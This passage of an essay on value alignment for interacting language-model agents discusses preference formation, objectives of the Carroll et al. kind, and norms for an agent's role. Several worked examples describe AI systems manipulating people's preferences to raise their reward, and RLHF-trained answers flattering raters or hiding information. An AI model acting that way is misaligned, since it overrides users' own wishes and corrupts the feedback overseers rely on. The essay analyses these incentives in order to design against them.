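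In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues compare reward functions to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, the extra circles added to make a theory fit the observed motions of the planets. They argue that pattern completion is simpler because it needs only one mechanism, which produces maximising behaviour as a special case when the context calls for it.

Their theory also takes a lot from outside, because it starts with a network already trained on a vast record of human tastes. Gemma could connect a Chanel handbag with luxury before any agent went on a date. Instead of picking a few utilities by hand, the researcher relies on billions of weights that nobody can easily read. This may give more realistic behaviour, but whether it is simpler depends on whether one counts only the assumptions a researcher writes down or everything the network contains.

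Some economists model how preferences form. Bisin and Verdier (2023) describe two decades of this work, including models of how cultural traits pass from parents to children. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, people's attitudes to risk depend on the market risks they have faced. In models of this kind, the researcher still has to supply the rule for how experience changes preferences.

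### Do the two views predict different choices?

Without further restrictions, a preference formed by exposure and a fixed utility function don't differ in the choices they can explain. Suppose an agent picks rock music on Monday and electronic music on Friday, after its friends have played electronic music all week. No fixed ranking of the two fits both choices. But a utility function can also take the agent's memories as an input, so that rock is worth more with Monday's memories and electronic music with Friday's. Any sequence of choices fits some function of this kind, and a sufficiently flexible pattern-completion network can also fit any sequence. Leibo and colleagues accept that both approaches can account for all the facts, and base their argument on simplicity. Stigler and Becker also say that direct proof of stable tastes is impossible, and ask readers to judge the assumption by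 its usefulness.

Narrower versions do make different predictions. A fixed ranking of three holidays can't contain a cycle, because no numbers satisfy

*u*(beach) > *u*(mountains) > *u*(city) > *u*(beach)

Pattern completion can produce a cycle of preferences. In an example by Leibo and colleagues, comparing a beach holiday with a mountain one brings out a person's concern for health, so they choose the beach. Comparing the mountains with a foreign city brings out their love of adventure, so they choose the mountains. Comparing the city with the beach brings out their intellectual interests, so they choose the city. Such a cycle would count against a fixed ranking of holidays if it kept recurring, since random choices produce a few cycles by chance.

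A researcher could also test the two explanations by offering the agent a watch that is cheaper than the designer bag, telling it that people admire the watch just as much, and making sure that no partner has ever worn one. If the agent wants distinction, as in Stigler and Becker's account, it should switch to the watch. Continuing to pay more for the bag would fit the weight of precedent, unless the agent didn't believe the claim about the watch.

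### Tests that separate the explanations

Four changes to the handbag experiment would help to tell the explanations apart. The table gives what each one predicts for the extra demand that the dates created:

| Change to the experiment | Evidence | Social utility | Changed taste | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal both bags' quality before the dates | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Probably remains |
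| Let the agent buy a bag that nobody will see | Remains | Disappears if the agent wants to be seen matching | Remains | Depends on what the model has learned about private choices |
| Delete the memories of the dates | Disappears | Disappears, unless the agent can still see what others carry | Remains if the taste is stored elsewhere | Disappears, unless training has absorbed the memories |
| Reverse the order of what the agent sees | Stays the same | Stays the same if only the totals count | May change | May change |

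Telling the agent how well made both bags are gives the clearest result, because the agent then can't learn this from its partners. If the dates still increase demand, something other than evidence about quality is causing the increase.

The results of removing the audience are harder to interpret. An agent that buys the bag for private use may have acquired a taste for it, but it may also be following a habit from public life. Cross and colleagues expect people to internalise status signals so fully that they sometimes keep them up in private. An agent with a fixed wish to match others, whether or not anyone is watching, would also buy the bag in private.

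Deleting memories shows where an agent stores its preference. If the weights haven't changed, deleting everything the agent has recorded since the start returns it to its original preferences, whether exposure changed its beliefs or its tastes. Deleting only the descriptions of the partners' bags and keeping the agent's own reflections would reveal more. A remaining note that the bag is well made would preserve a belief about quality, while a note that the agent is the kind of person who carries such a bag would preserve something closer to a taste.

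To test the effect of order, half of the agents could see four designer bags and then four canvas bags, and the other half the reverse. Equally reliable, independent pieces of evidence lead to the same belief in any order, but a changing taste can depend on the order. Suppose an agent values the designer bag at 5, and each designer bag it sees moves that value a fifth of the way towards 10, while each canvas bag moves it a fifth of the way towards 0. Seeing one designer bag and then one canvas bag takes the value from 5 to 6 to 4.8, while the reverse order takes it from 5 to 4 to 5.2. Language models may also respond to order for reasons other than changing tastes. Cho and colleagues found that agents changed their answers more often if they read the disagreeing peers first. An order effect would therefore rule out perfect weighing of evidence, but not imperfect weighing.

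Cross and colleagues ran none of these tests in isolation. Their goods came in three quality tiers, which no run revealed to the agents. The market without dates removed the audience, the conversations and the sight of others' belongings all at once. No run deleted memories or reversed the order of exposure. The influencers criticised luxury goods only after the goods had become popular, and no other group heard the criticism first. The runs with fixed prices and invented brands addressed different questions.

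The agents' design also limits what we can learn from the simulation about pattern completion. Cross and colleagues built March and Olsen's three questions into every agent's prompts, so the results can't show that agents would reason this way without them. A useful comparison would keep the dates but replace the three questions with instructions to list the options, estimate their consequences and pick the best. If demand for designer goods rose just as much, the questions would not be the cause.

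Cross and colleagues don't keep to one explanation. They reject utility functions, but attribute the bidding wars to the "social utility" of the dates and say that agents wanted the goods to gain approval. Those phrases describe an agent that values what others think of it, which a fixed utility function can represent.

### Stable weights and shifting preferences

Evidence also suggests that single models have fairly coherent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility scale to the answers. The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. An agent can have coherent preferences and also form preferences in context, although the two seem to conflict.

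Leibo and colleagues define preference relative to context. Given the text *u*, an agent prefers *x* to *y* if it is more likely to choose *x*. Its choices may form a consistent ranking for one *u* and a different, equally consistent ranking for another. If an agent answers one set of prompts coherently, a utility function can summarise those answers well, but the same function may not fit its answers once the context changes. Leibo and colleagues also expect people and models to give different results when choosing between pairs than when ranking a whole list, because both people and models react to order and framing.

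A simple formula shows how the stable and the changing parts fit together. Let the log-odds of choosing the designer bag over the canvas one be

*d* + *e* × *n*

where *n* is the number of dates with a designer bag that the agent remembers. The weights determine *d*, the model's initial leaning, and *e*, its sensitivity to precedent. With *d* = −1 and *e* = 0.5, the agent picks the designer bag 27 per cent of the time at first, 50 per cent after two dates and 73 per cent after four. Its preference has reversed although *d* and *e* are the same as before. One could call the 27 per cent its real preference, but the readiness to change is just as much a property of the weights.

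Testing an agent with an empty memory measures only *d*. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 agents favoured the letter M over Q only once they had a history. A utility scale fitted to their first choices would have given both letters the same value and left out the later preference for M, which decided the outcome.

The initial leaning can itself depend on the prompt. Besides studying banner colours, Cross and colleagues had agents order coffee in a café. Agents with personas from Kerala overwhelmingly chose cow's milk. Those from Los Angeles leaned towards oat milk and black coffee, and ordered black coffee significantly more often on dates. Cross and colleagues describe this as slow cultural learning stored in the model combined with fast learning from recent experience. But both groups ran on the same weights, which contained the associations with both Kerala and Los Angeles, and the persona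 determined which ones an agent used.

Leibo and colleagues expect a model's weights to prevail when they conflict with its context. They say that norms people have absorbed through repetition resist argument, and that training changes a model's behaviour more robustly than a prompt does. In conformity experiments, however, Hussain and Nielbo's models often gave up correct answers when their peers contradicted them, though much more often on obscure facts than on a broader set of exam questions. The experiments tested facts rather than norms, but the pattern suggests that what a model learns in training holds up better when it has learned it well.

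A preference can also move from context into the model's weights. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation, after the process by which the brain turns memories of particular events into lasting knowledge. For an agent, it would mean training the model on the agent's own memories and actions. Before the training, deleting the memories of the dates removes their influence. Afterwards, the agent may keep choosing the designer bag even if those memories are deleted. Its preference for the bag would then meet Bowles's standard for a changed preference if the agent also chose the bag in settings unlike the dates.

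## What should designers write down as the value function of agents that influence one another?

If exposure can change what agents prefer, a designer who tells them to satisfy preferences has to decide which preferences count. Suppose a population of agents chooses between two note-taking apps, A and B. Before any agent has seen what the others use, each values A at 1.0 and B at 0.8. Seeing one app everywhere changes both values:

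| Situation | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| After A has spread | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| After B has spread | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Agents surveyed after one of the apps had spread would prefer that app, whether it was A or B. Judging by later preferences would therefore make whichever app spread look like the right one.

Suppose the designer adds an agent that writes reviews, and rewards it each round with the value the others place on the app they use. Pushing an app takes one round and changes the others' tastes from the next round on. During that round, they get only 0.5 because of the advertising. Over ten rounds, leaving them alone with A gives the reviewer a total reward of 10 × 1.0 = 10. Pushing A gives it 0.5 + 9 × 1.3 = 12.2, and pushing B gives it 0.5 + 9 × 1.2 = 11.3. So even a reviewer that can push only B, perhaps because B's maker runs it, gets more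 reward by changing everyone's tastes than by leaving them alone, although all the agents preferred A at the start.

These sums assume that a point under the new tastes is worth as much as a point under the old ones. Utility theory doesn't justify this, because a utility scale only compares options for someone with a given set of tastes. But a reward that adds up ratings or clicks still counts them equally, whether they came before or after the tastes changed.

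### Why the value function depends on the other agents

Strictly speaking, a designer writes down a reward or a goal, and the value function follows from it. It also depends on what everyone else does. For agent *i*, the value of a plan is

*V*ᵢ = expected sum over time of *r*ᵢ(situation, own action, others' actions)

Suppose an assistant earns one point a day for each contact its user can reach through a messaging app. If three of the user's ten contacts use one app and seven use another, a month on the first app is worth 90 points and a month on the second is worth 210. If four contacts then switch from the second app to the first, the two values swap, even though the designer's reward rule hasn't changed.

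Ferrarotti and colleagues describe this as a constantly shifting environment, in which every agent has to keep learning to keep up with what the others learn. A value that an agent estimated last month may therefore be wrong for this month's population. Writing "the second app is worth 210" into the agent would be a mistake, because it would keep the user on that app after their contacts had left.

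In the messaging example, the designer at least knows what to reward. The note-taking apps present a harder problem because the tastes that determine the reward can change too.

### Rewards that an agent can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an agent's task has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. They add a variable θ for everything that affects how a person judges what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for a step becomes *R*_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the state.

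A policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest total according to *R*_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ that people could reach. The choice between the apps is ambiguous because A is best according to people's initial tastes and B is best according to their tastes after B spreads. Adding θ to the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide which θ to use for scoring policies.

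Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. Pushing B looks like manipulation if B is a gambling app, but like good teaching if B is a language course that users come to love. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, so it can't determine whether the influence is desirable.

They compare eight possible objectives:

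| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards changing people's tastes |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with | Ignores what the person wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The preferences the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
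| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, which the system may not influence | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | All reachable preferences, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

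The app example shows why ParetoUD is restrictive. Suppose that without steering, half the users would end up with each app, because many never hear of A. By the initial tastes, the average value is 0.9, and spreading A to everyone would raise it to 1.0. But by the tastes of people who have come to prefer B, spreading A would lower the average from 1.05 to 0.9. Spreading B also fails, because it would lower the average from 0.9 to 0.8 by the initial tastes. Only doing nothing passes the test, even though everyone would have chosen A at the start.

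Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their model concerns people whose preferences an AI system can change. The mathematics also works for agents that change one another's preferences, but a person who has come to love B can reasonably ask others to respect that, whereas a shopping agent that comes to prefer B while working for someone who wants A is doing its job worse.

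### Keeping the user's preferences fixed

For a purchase that takes a few minutes, a sensible objective is to satisfy the preferences the user had when giving the instruction. The agent can still learn from others' choices, but only as evidence about the options, so popularity alone adds nothing to an option's score. Suppose the user values A at 1.0 if it keeps notes safe and at 0 if it loses them. If seeing other agents leave A reduces the agent's confidence in A's safety from 100 to 70 per cent, A's expected value falls to 0.7 and the agent should buy B.

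To apply this objective, the agent has to distinguish learning from a change in taste. When users' valuation of B rises from 0.8 to 1.2, they may have discovered useful features, or they may have grown fond of what they see every day. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* a version in which the agent satisfies the preferences a person would have if better informed, or after more thought. This covers changes that come from learning, but not cases where a person's tastes drift, adapt to an addictive environment, or change because the person decided to practise an art in order to appreciate it. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) argue in *The alignment problem's problem* that critics have nonetheless been too quick to dismiss idealised preferences as a target.

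The agent also has only an estimate of what its user wants. Reusens and colleagues list the usual sources for this estimate as the prompt, the conversation history, past behaviour and demographic details, and cite evidence that models given a persona follow uncommon preferences least reliably. When these sources don't show what the user wants, the agent needs another basis for its choice, and what its peers chose is an easy substitute.

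Over longer periods, optimising for fixed preferences can stop people from changing them. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, likes at the start and then optimises for that. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would later have questioned them. Updating the preferences from time to time may not help, because a user whom the system has kept in the same state will probably express the same preferences.

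Fixing the preferences doesn't even remove every reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, no matter how unhappy he becomes.

### Adding a term for other people's choices

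Sometimes a user benefits from choosing what others choose. A designer can use the formula for social utility from the handbag example, *v* + *J* × *s*. Suppose *v*, an app's own worth, is 1.0 for app A and 0.8 for app B, and *J*, the value of matching others, is 0.5. If everyone uses A, A is worth 1.5 to each user. If everyone uses B, B is worth 1.3 to each user, and a user who switches to A alone gets only 1.0.

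B is the better choice for an individual once more than 70 per cent of the others use it. The population can therefore stay with B even though everyone would be better off if all switched to A together. No agent is making a mistake, since one that switched alone would lose 0.3 points.

The term also gives agents a reason to recruit. If half of the population uses A, an agent whose user has A scores 1.25. It could raise its score to 1.5 by persuading everyone else to use A. A designer could prevent this by scoring the agent with the share that A would have had if the agent had not promoted it, but someone would have to estimate that share.

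The right value of *J* depends on the user and the product. It may be large for a messaging app and should be close to zero for private notes. If a designer gives every agent the same positive *J*, agents will favor popular options even for users who don't care about popularity. Counting popularity as both evidence of quality and a benefit in itself is legitimate only if popularity is both.

People can care about how others fare as well as what others choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe models in which one person's utility includes another's. If two friends each add half of the other's utility to their own, a gift initially worth 1 point to one friend raises that friend's utility by 1.33 points and the other's by 0.67. Such models can represent a parent's concern for a child, which a model of purely private preferences leaves out.

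Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the added term can't distinguish good social influence from bad. Someone may follow an oppressive norm because everyone around them does, and a high *J* would describe that person's choices well. An agent that maximised the formula would help keep the norm in place.

### Scoring by preferences as they change

The case for using current preferences is that the person who lives with a result should be the one who judges it. Many recommender systems use current preferences because they learn from clicks, which reflect what the user likes at that moment.

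The main failure is the incentive to steer, which the reviewer had in the app example. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates this at first, so the reward is −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at +100. Over three or more steps, the system earns more reward by converting him than by leaving him alone.

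They also prove a more general result for problems with two sets of tastes and a change that can't be undone. Every optimal policy makes the change if the best long-run average reward is clearly higher after it than without it and the agent plans far enough ahead. Both apps meet the reward condition, since 1.3 and 1.2 are higher than 1.0. With one round of advertising, pushing A is worthwhile over three or more rounds, and pushing B over four or more.

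A designer could stop the reviewer from pushing either app by having it plan only two rounds ahead. But no planning horizon removes all the incentives to influence people. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

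Judging only by final preferences is worse, because the initial resistance then no longer counts against the agent. Carroll and colleagues see something like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's comparisons of its answers. People make these comparisons after reading the answers, so an answer can gain by flattering them or hiding information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises RLHF for almost the opposite reason. Its data are a static snapshot, and the deployed model keeps following them while users change. Both criticisms can be right, because an answer can influence the judge during training, and the judgement then stays fixed for months.

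Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. They propose treating alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop. This addresses the right quantity, but someone still has to say which developments are good, as with the gambling app and the language course.

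### Replacing preferences with norms for the agent's role

People can help friends whose wishes change even if they have no theory of which wishes count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building on this by judging an agent against standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. In their description, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending one option is best, lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others.

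For the note-taking apps, the standard might require agents to base recommendations on the user's stated needs, to say when they are recommending an app because it is popular, and never to promote an app to change what people want. An agent's score then doesn't rise when the value of A goes from 1.0 to 1.3, so the agent gains nothing by causing that change.

This is less of a break with current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want. The difference matters when the standard conflicts with what people want. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but many of them might also agree that copyright holders should have a veto.

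In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would ever agree on one set of values, even with unlimited time and information. They compare society to a quilt of different communities held together by conventions and institutions. They want agents to have more information about their context, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support, even if both run on the same model. They also want communities to shape the norms of the agents they use, agents to keep adapting in response to approval and disapproval, and authority over agents to be divided among many bodies.

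But continual adaptation brings the original problem back. If agents learn what is appropriate from one another, a norm can spread the way an app does. An agent that has learned "assistants recommend B" in a population where B has spread is following a norm that exposure produced. Leibo and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that shared ideas of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. Their 2026 paper describes norms as largely arbitrary in content and able to change rapidly.

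Leibo and colleagues respond to the worry about manipulated feedback by saying that designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This describes what the mechanisms should do more than how to build them. Building them is hard when agents copy one another, because feedback from a thousand agents may repeat the views of a few.

At least part of the standard therefore has to come from outside the population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate it, and expect them to agree more easily on a few norms than on how to rank every outcome. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the negotiation can endorse unacceptable values if some of the parties hold them, and proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can override. This protects against a bad agreement, but people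 can then dispute who sets the minimum.

Norms also leave a lot undecided. An agent can't work out which app its user needs from a rule against manipulation, so it still has to learn the user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and treat preferences as information about what people value.

### The defence of preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that this needn't be a defect. He borrows a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists such as John Rawls first describe a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theorists such as Amartya Sen start from existing injustices and reduce them. RLHF fits the non-ideal approach, since people compare two answers, developers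 fix the worst harms, and the process repeats.

Pattison supports this with two older objections to ideal theory. One is that the option closest to an ideal in most respects may not be the second best, so knowing the ideal can mislead. The other is that once someone has broken an ideal down into principles that are valuable on their own, the ideal adds nothing. In the version published in 2026, he describes the lack of fixed principles and the constant updating as strengths when problems are complex and people disagree.

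This is a good reason to think a shopping agent doesn't need a complete theory of value before it can buy things. The argument is weaker when preferences shift, because repeated correction removes only the faults that judges still recognise. Once B has spread, judges whose tastes have shifted will approve of agents that recommend B, and another round of comparisons will confirm that approval. A developer could keep Pattison's method and reduce this risk by also asking judges who haven't seen what is popular. If the two groups disagree, exposure to what is popular may be the reason.

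### An objective for the whole population

The objectives so far score one agent's conduct or one user's satisfaction. A designer could instead score the population. The traditional way is to add up what everyone wants:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the usual justification for adding up people's utilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI system and all the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem takes the individual utilities as given. If 100 people use the apps, the total for A is 100 by their initial tastes, and the total after exposure is 130 if A has spread and 120 if B has. The designer still has to choose whose tastes count, and if 60 people copied a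 taste from one reviewer, the sum counts it 60 times.

A designer can limit herding without ranking the apps. Suppose 60 per cent of agents choose A and 40 per cent choose B when they see no social signal. The divergence *D* from the song experiment measures how far a population has moved from this baseline. If B's share rises to 90 per cent, *D* is 0.55. A designer who allows a *D* of at most 0.1 would let B's share rise to about 62 per cent or A's to about 81 per cent.

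Such a limit applies directly to the group's behaviour, which no test of a single agent's preferences measures, but it treats the independent baseline as correct. If the early users of B found out that A loses notes, the limit would still keep 38 per cent of the population on A. Agents could also meet the limit by choosing at random in the right proportions, without regard to what their users need. The limit is therefore safer as a trigger for investigation than as a quantity for agents to optimise.

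Where options differ in quality and someone has to find the good ones, a reward for exploration makes more sense. In the example of Rogers's paradox, searchers in the group with the best mix could earn about 1.3 points more by switching to copying. A bonus of that size for each search would remove this incentive and keep the group at its best mix. If more agents copied, copying would earn less than searching with the bonus, and some would return to searching. In training, the bonus is only a number, so it doesn't reduce the group's real payoff.

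The bonus has to reward search that produces information for other agents, since agents could otherwise collect it for pointless variety. More exploration is also not enough by itself, as Jha and colleagues found when they forced their agents to try new options.

### Why approving each agent doesn't approve the group

Suppose a reviewer of AI products allows each agent to raise people's valuation of B by up to 0.05. One agent can then raise B only from 0.80 to 0.85, which seems harmless because A is still ahead at 1.0. But if eight approved agents each do this to the same people, B reaches 1.2 and overtakes A, even though every agent kept to its limit.

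A comparison with inaction can miss the same effect. Carroll and colleagues define an agent's influence as the difference between how preferences develop with it and how they would develop if it did nothing. Suppose ten agents are promoting B and any nine of them are enough to make it spread. B would still have spread if any one agent had done nothing, so by this definition none of the ten has influence. A reviewer who checks them one at a time would therefore miss that together they changed the population's preferences. The right comparison is with a world in which all ten are inactive.

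Approval of an agent also does not last when the population changes. An agent's best action depends on what the others do, so one that behaved well among earlier agents may behave differently among new ones, even if its own weights and prompt stay the same. Ferrarotti and colleagues add that responsibility becomes hard to trace when agents learn from one another, because an error may pass through many of them before it does harm.

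Tests of single agents can still provide inputs for a simulation of the group, as in the work on networks. But the reviewer then approves a specific setup: the mix of agents, the connections between them, and how they are shown one another's choices. Changing any of these requires a new simulation.

### What to put in the objective and what to put in the surroundings

A designer can also leave the agents' objective alone and change what they see, when they see it, and which other agents they meet. A useful rule is to put into the objective whatever the agent should do in any company, and to put into the surroundings whatever depends on how many agents there are and how they are connected:

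| Aim | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy what this user needs | Objective | It differs from user to user |
| Match the user's friends where that helps | Objective, as a social term | The benefit belongs to the user |
| Don't promote options to change tastes | Norm for the agent's role | It should hold in any population |
| Keep early luck from deciding the outcome | Surroundings: hide counts at first | An agent can't tell luck from quality by looking at a count |
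| Avoid identical mistakes | Surroundings: mix models | Variety is a property of the group |
| Avoid sudden shifts in demand | Surroundings: stagger model updates | One agent's update does little by itself |

Banerjee proposed keeping the first few people from seeing one another's choices, which a shop can do by hiding its counts at first. If each agent independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A over B, B is ahead after five choices in 32 per cent of cases, but after 101 choices in only about 2 per cent. A shop that hides its counts until 101 agents have chosen independently will rarely give B an accidental lead. But these choices reflect only what the agents prefer at first sight, which may not be what serves their users best.

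Mixing models adds less variety than one might expect, because different models make many of the same errors and favour many of the same options. Differences between users may add more, if the agents represent those users accurately. Agents that buy for people with different needs have good reasons to choose different products, and this variety doesn't leave the users worse off.

Changing the surroundings of language-model agents has a practical advantage because their goal is usually stated in words, leaving no explicit function for a designer to edit. Telling an agent to resist its peers also makes it reject good advice. In the song experiment, letting agents read more songs reduced herding without changing their goal.

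Leibo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for AI safety in general. They think the challenge is more to strengthen the institutions around each agent than to perfect the agent itself. They would divide the work among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. For shopping agents, users could state their needs, developers could set the norms for the role, and the shop could decide when to show counts. A regulator could then compare the whole market with an independent baseline.

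But those who control the agents' surroundings have their own interests. A shop may earn more by ranking products by popularity or by selling places in the top row, and Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. A developer that makes its agents explore for everyone's benefit may also lose customers to one whose agents only copy. A rule that binds every developer would remove that disadvantage.

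A good environment doesn't make up for a bad objective either. In the app example, the reviewer earns more when people's tastes change and can change them with words alone, so hiding the counts would not stop it. Its designer would have to stop rewarding it for the tastes it creates.
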